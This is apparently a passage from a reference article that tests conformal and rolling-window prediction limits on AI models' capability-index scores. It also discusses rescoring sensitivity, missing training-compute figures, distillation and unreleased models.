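- adaptive conformal inference (ACI) with a step of 0.05, a starting level of 0.1 and all past models.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day, so every method sets both limits before it learns either score.

| Release | Score | Fixed | Window | Discount | ACI |
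|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 2.29 | 2.28, miss | 2.28, miss | infinite | 2.28, miss |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | 2.22 | 2.28 | 2.29 | infinite | infinite |
| GPT-4.5, February | 2.09 | 2.28 | 2.29 | infinite | infinite |
| o3, April | 2.51 | 2.28, miss | 2.29, miss | infinite | infinite |
| o4-mini, April | 2.47 | 2.28, miss | 2.29, miss | infinite | infinite |
| Claude Opus 4, May | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
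| Grok 4, July | 2.51 | 2.28, miss | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5, August | 2.65 | 2.28, miss | 2.51, miss | 2.51, miss | 2.51, miss |
| **Misses** | | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| **Uninformative limits** | | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The fixed limit fails first on o3-mini, by 0.01 units, and then by wide margins on o3, o4-mini, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The five highest scores all fall among the last eight models, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the 17 models were exchangeable, so even this short list is hard to reconcile with exchangeability.

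The rolling window fails on the same releases except Grok 4, because by then o3 had entered the window and raised the limit to 2.51. Updating therefore prevented a failure on only one release out of eight. The window adjusted to each jump only after it had happened, and o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 were all jumps.

With the discount, only GPT-5 exceeds its limit, but this is weak evidence for the method because only three of the eight releases had finite limits. At a discount of 0.95 per release, a finite 90% limit requires 13 past models. Only 12 scores were known when o3 and o4-mini came out, so the first five releases had no finite limit.

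o3-mini exceeds ACI's limit, which lowers ACI's working level from 0.1 to 0.055. At that level ACI needs more past models than the list contains, so the next four limits are infinite. These happen to include the limits for o3 and o4-mini, the two releases that exceeded both the fixed and rolling-window limits. By May the level has risen to 0.075 and the list has grown to 14 models, enough for a finite limit again. GPT-5 then exceeds that limit. Two of ACI's four finite limits fail, the same proportion as for the rolling window.

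The replay has too few tests to rank the methods reliably, but it shows that counting only misses would favour the method that was most often uninformative.

### How much depends on the scores

Ho and colleagues present the 17 models as examples of notable systems, not as a complete record. All of them come from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The list omits Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2025. The choice of models directly affects the result, because if the list included only record-setters, every new model would exceed a limit set at the highest past score.

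The scores were also estimated in hindsight. Ho and colleagues fitted all 179 models in their data together, and 12 of their benchmarks came out in 2025, after the nine calibration models. A forecaster in January 2025 could not have known these scores for the calibration models, so the replay gives every method better information than it would have had then.

Grok 4 and o3 have the same score to two decimal places, and the replay counts the tie as a hit. If Grok 4's unrounded score were slightly higher than o3's, the window would miss five releases and the discount would miss two. ACI would still miss two, but only because missing Grok 4 would have made its limit for GPT-5 infinite.

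Later estimates put Grok 4 just below o3, at 146.91 and 147.06 on the index that Epoch AI published in 2026. They also put o3-mini below o1 instead of above it. Repeating the whole replay with the 2026 scores gives these results, again calculated for this reference:

| Method | Misses with the 2025 scores | Misses with the 2026 scores | Uninformative limits, 2025 and 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
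| Fixed | o3-mini, o3, o4-mini, Grok 4, GPT-5 | o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, GPT-5 | 0 and 0 |
| Window | o3-mini, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 | o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 | 0 and 0 |
| Discount | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 5 and 5 |
| ACI | o3-mini, GPT-5 | o3, o4-mini | 4 and 3 |

The revised scores barely change ACI's totals, but they change which models get infinite limits, even though the revision is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. In the first replay, o3-mini fell outside its limit by 0.01 units, which made ACI's limits infinite before o3 and o4-mini arrived. With the revised scores, o3-mini stays within its limit, so ACI keeps finite limits through the spring and misses both models. It then issues infinite limits for the last three releases, including GPT-5.

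GPT-4 held the top score on the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model has led for a third as long. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven weeks* (2026). Each new leader exceeds any limit set at the highest score so far, which counts as a miss. A forecaster who tested such a limit during GPT-4's year in the lead would have seen no misses and might have concluded that the limit was too cautious.

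### A larger replay with 132 test releases

Epoch AI's scores also allow a test on many more models, including small and open-weight ones. Its list has 163 models released between January 2024 and June 2026. The calculation below, made for this reference, uses a rolling window in which the models from each half-year set a 90% upper limit for the next half-year. This leaves 132 releases as tests. A second version accounts for the trend by raising each limit by half a year of progress.

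The trend uses Epoch AI's two estimated rates for the frontier, 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The replay switches from the slower to the faster rate in July 2025. The switch was feasible by then because the record for reasoning models had risen 11 points in the nine months from o1-mini to o3-pro, or about 15 points a year.

| Calibration models | Test models | Limit without trend | Coverage without trend | Coverage with trend |
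|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 from early 2024 | 31 from late 2024 | 127.6 | 52% | 71% |
| 31 from late 2024 | 33 from early 2025 | 135.8 | 27% | 45% |
| 33 from early 2025 | 27 from late 2025 | 146.4 | 59% | 96% |
| 27 from late 2025 | 41 from early 2026 | 153.3 | 68% | 95% |

Without a trend, limits recalibrated every six months cover 69 of the 132 releases, or 52%, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating is still better than leaving a limit unchanged, since the limit from early 2024 would have covered none of the 33 models from early 2025.

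The trend makes a much larger difference than recalibration alone, as long as the rate is right. The slower rate was far too low in the first two half-years, when reasoning models arrived, but coverage rises above the target in the last two. A forecaster at the time would not have had even that slower rate, because Epoch AI estimated it with later data. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record had risen by only about 3 points a year, so someone extrapolating in mid-2024 would probably have set the limit even lower.

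Overall coverage is again a poor guide to coverage of the models that matter most. In early 2026, the limit without a trend covered only 6 of the 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but 22 of the 23 from other developers. With the trend, it covered 16 of the 18 from those three companies, missing only GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

Like the smaller replay, this one is weakened by scores that come from hindsight and limits that ignore compute. The list for early 2024 also includes many small models, such as Gemma 2B and StarCoder 2 3B, while later lists include few, so some of the apparent drift comes from which models Epoch AI chose to evaluate. Several releases come from the same family and share training methods, so the 132 tests provide less evidence than tests of 132 independent models would.

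### Why the frontier replays leave out compute

A band for a compute threshold requires training-compute figures, but too few frontier models have them. In the table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of GPT-4's lead, the training-compute column is blank for o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which are half of the test models in the 17-model replay. The table lists 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, but labels both figures "Speculative". Figures are still missing in 2026 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, though the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

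Guessing the missing compute values would add a large error. With the slope that Ho and colleagues estimate, a compute figure wrong by a factor of three moves the base forecast by 0.18 units, nearly the whole 90% margin of 0.19 in the running example (calculated for this reference). Calibration would account for the error if it were similar for every model, but estimates for secretive laboratories may be wrong by different amounts and in different directions.

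Pimpale and colleagues faced the same problem when they forecast the abilities of AI agents. They preferred a method based on release date and Elo ratings partly because both are public for frontier models.

Even a disclosed compute figure can be the wrong measure, because it leaves out the computation that reasoning models use for each answer. That amount varies within the 17-model list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 64,000 tokens for thinking, while Claude Opus 4 could use up to 16,000.

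A distilled model's compute figure also leaves out the larger model's training run, and Ho and colleagues note that public information often doesn't reveal which models are distilled. They think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Both are test models in the replay, so o3's score may partly result from GPT-4.5's training compute.

Synthetic data, which is training text generated by other models, causes a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think that many recent models used it, but they don't know how much, or what amount should exclude a model. If developers gradually shift computation from the final training run to generating data, scores at a given level of recorded compute will rise. This affects a band in the same way as any other drift, even if the total computation behind each score hasn't fallen.

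DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores almost the same as GPT-5 on the index. It was released eight months later and used about a seventh of the estimated training compute. Better algorithms could explain the difference in compute, but so could distillation, synthetic data, longer reasoning or an error in the speculative estimate for GPT-5, and these explanations are hard to separate.

For closed models whose compute is known or estimated, the relation between compute and scores also depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that scores clearly rose with compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but found no clear rise on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A compute-based prediction band for frontier mathematics could therefore be little narrower than one that ignored compute.

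### Models that never enter the record

Every test so far covers models that outsiders could evaluate. A laboratory may train a stronger model and use it internally, give it to selected partners or never release it. The calibration set then lacks that model's residual, and the coverage figures don't count a miss if its score falls outside the band.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows that this gap can matter. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, partners in its Project Glasswing programme were already using it to find and fix bugs, before any public release. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one. The Epoch AI list has no model named Mythos among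 releases up to July 2026, so a replay of that list would leave it out.

Some unreleased systems appear in the record without a score. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician with a date of May 2026, the status "Unreleased" and no value on the index.

The effect on a band depends on how far private models are ahead of released ones. If laboratories finish each model three months before its release, a 90% limit that is right for today's releases is three months out of date for the models they are finishing now. In the running example, that limit would cover 78% of those models, or 61% with a six-month lead. Laboratories can also shelve disappointing models, which has the opposite effect because it keeps weaker models out of the public record. Outsiders can't measure the net effect because the scores they would need are private.
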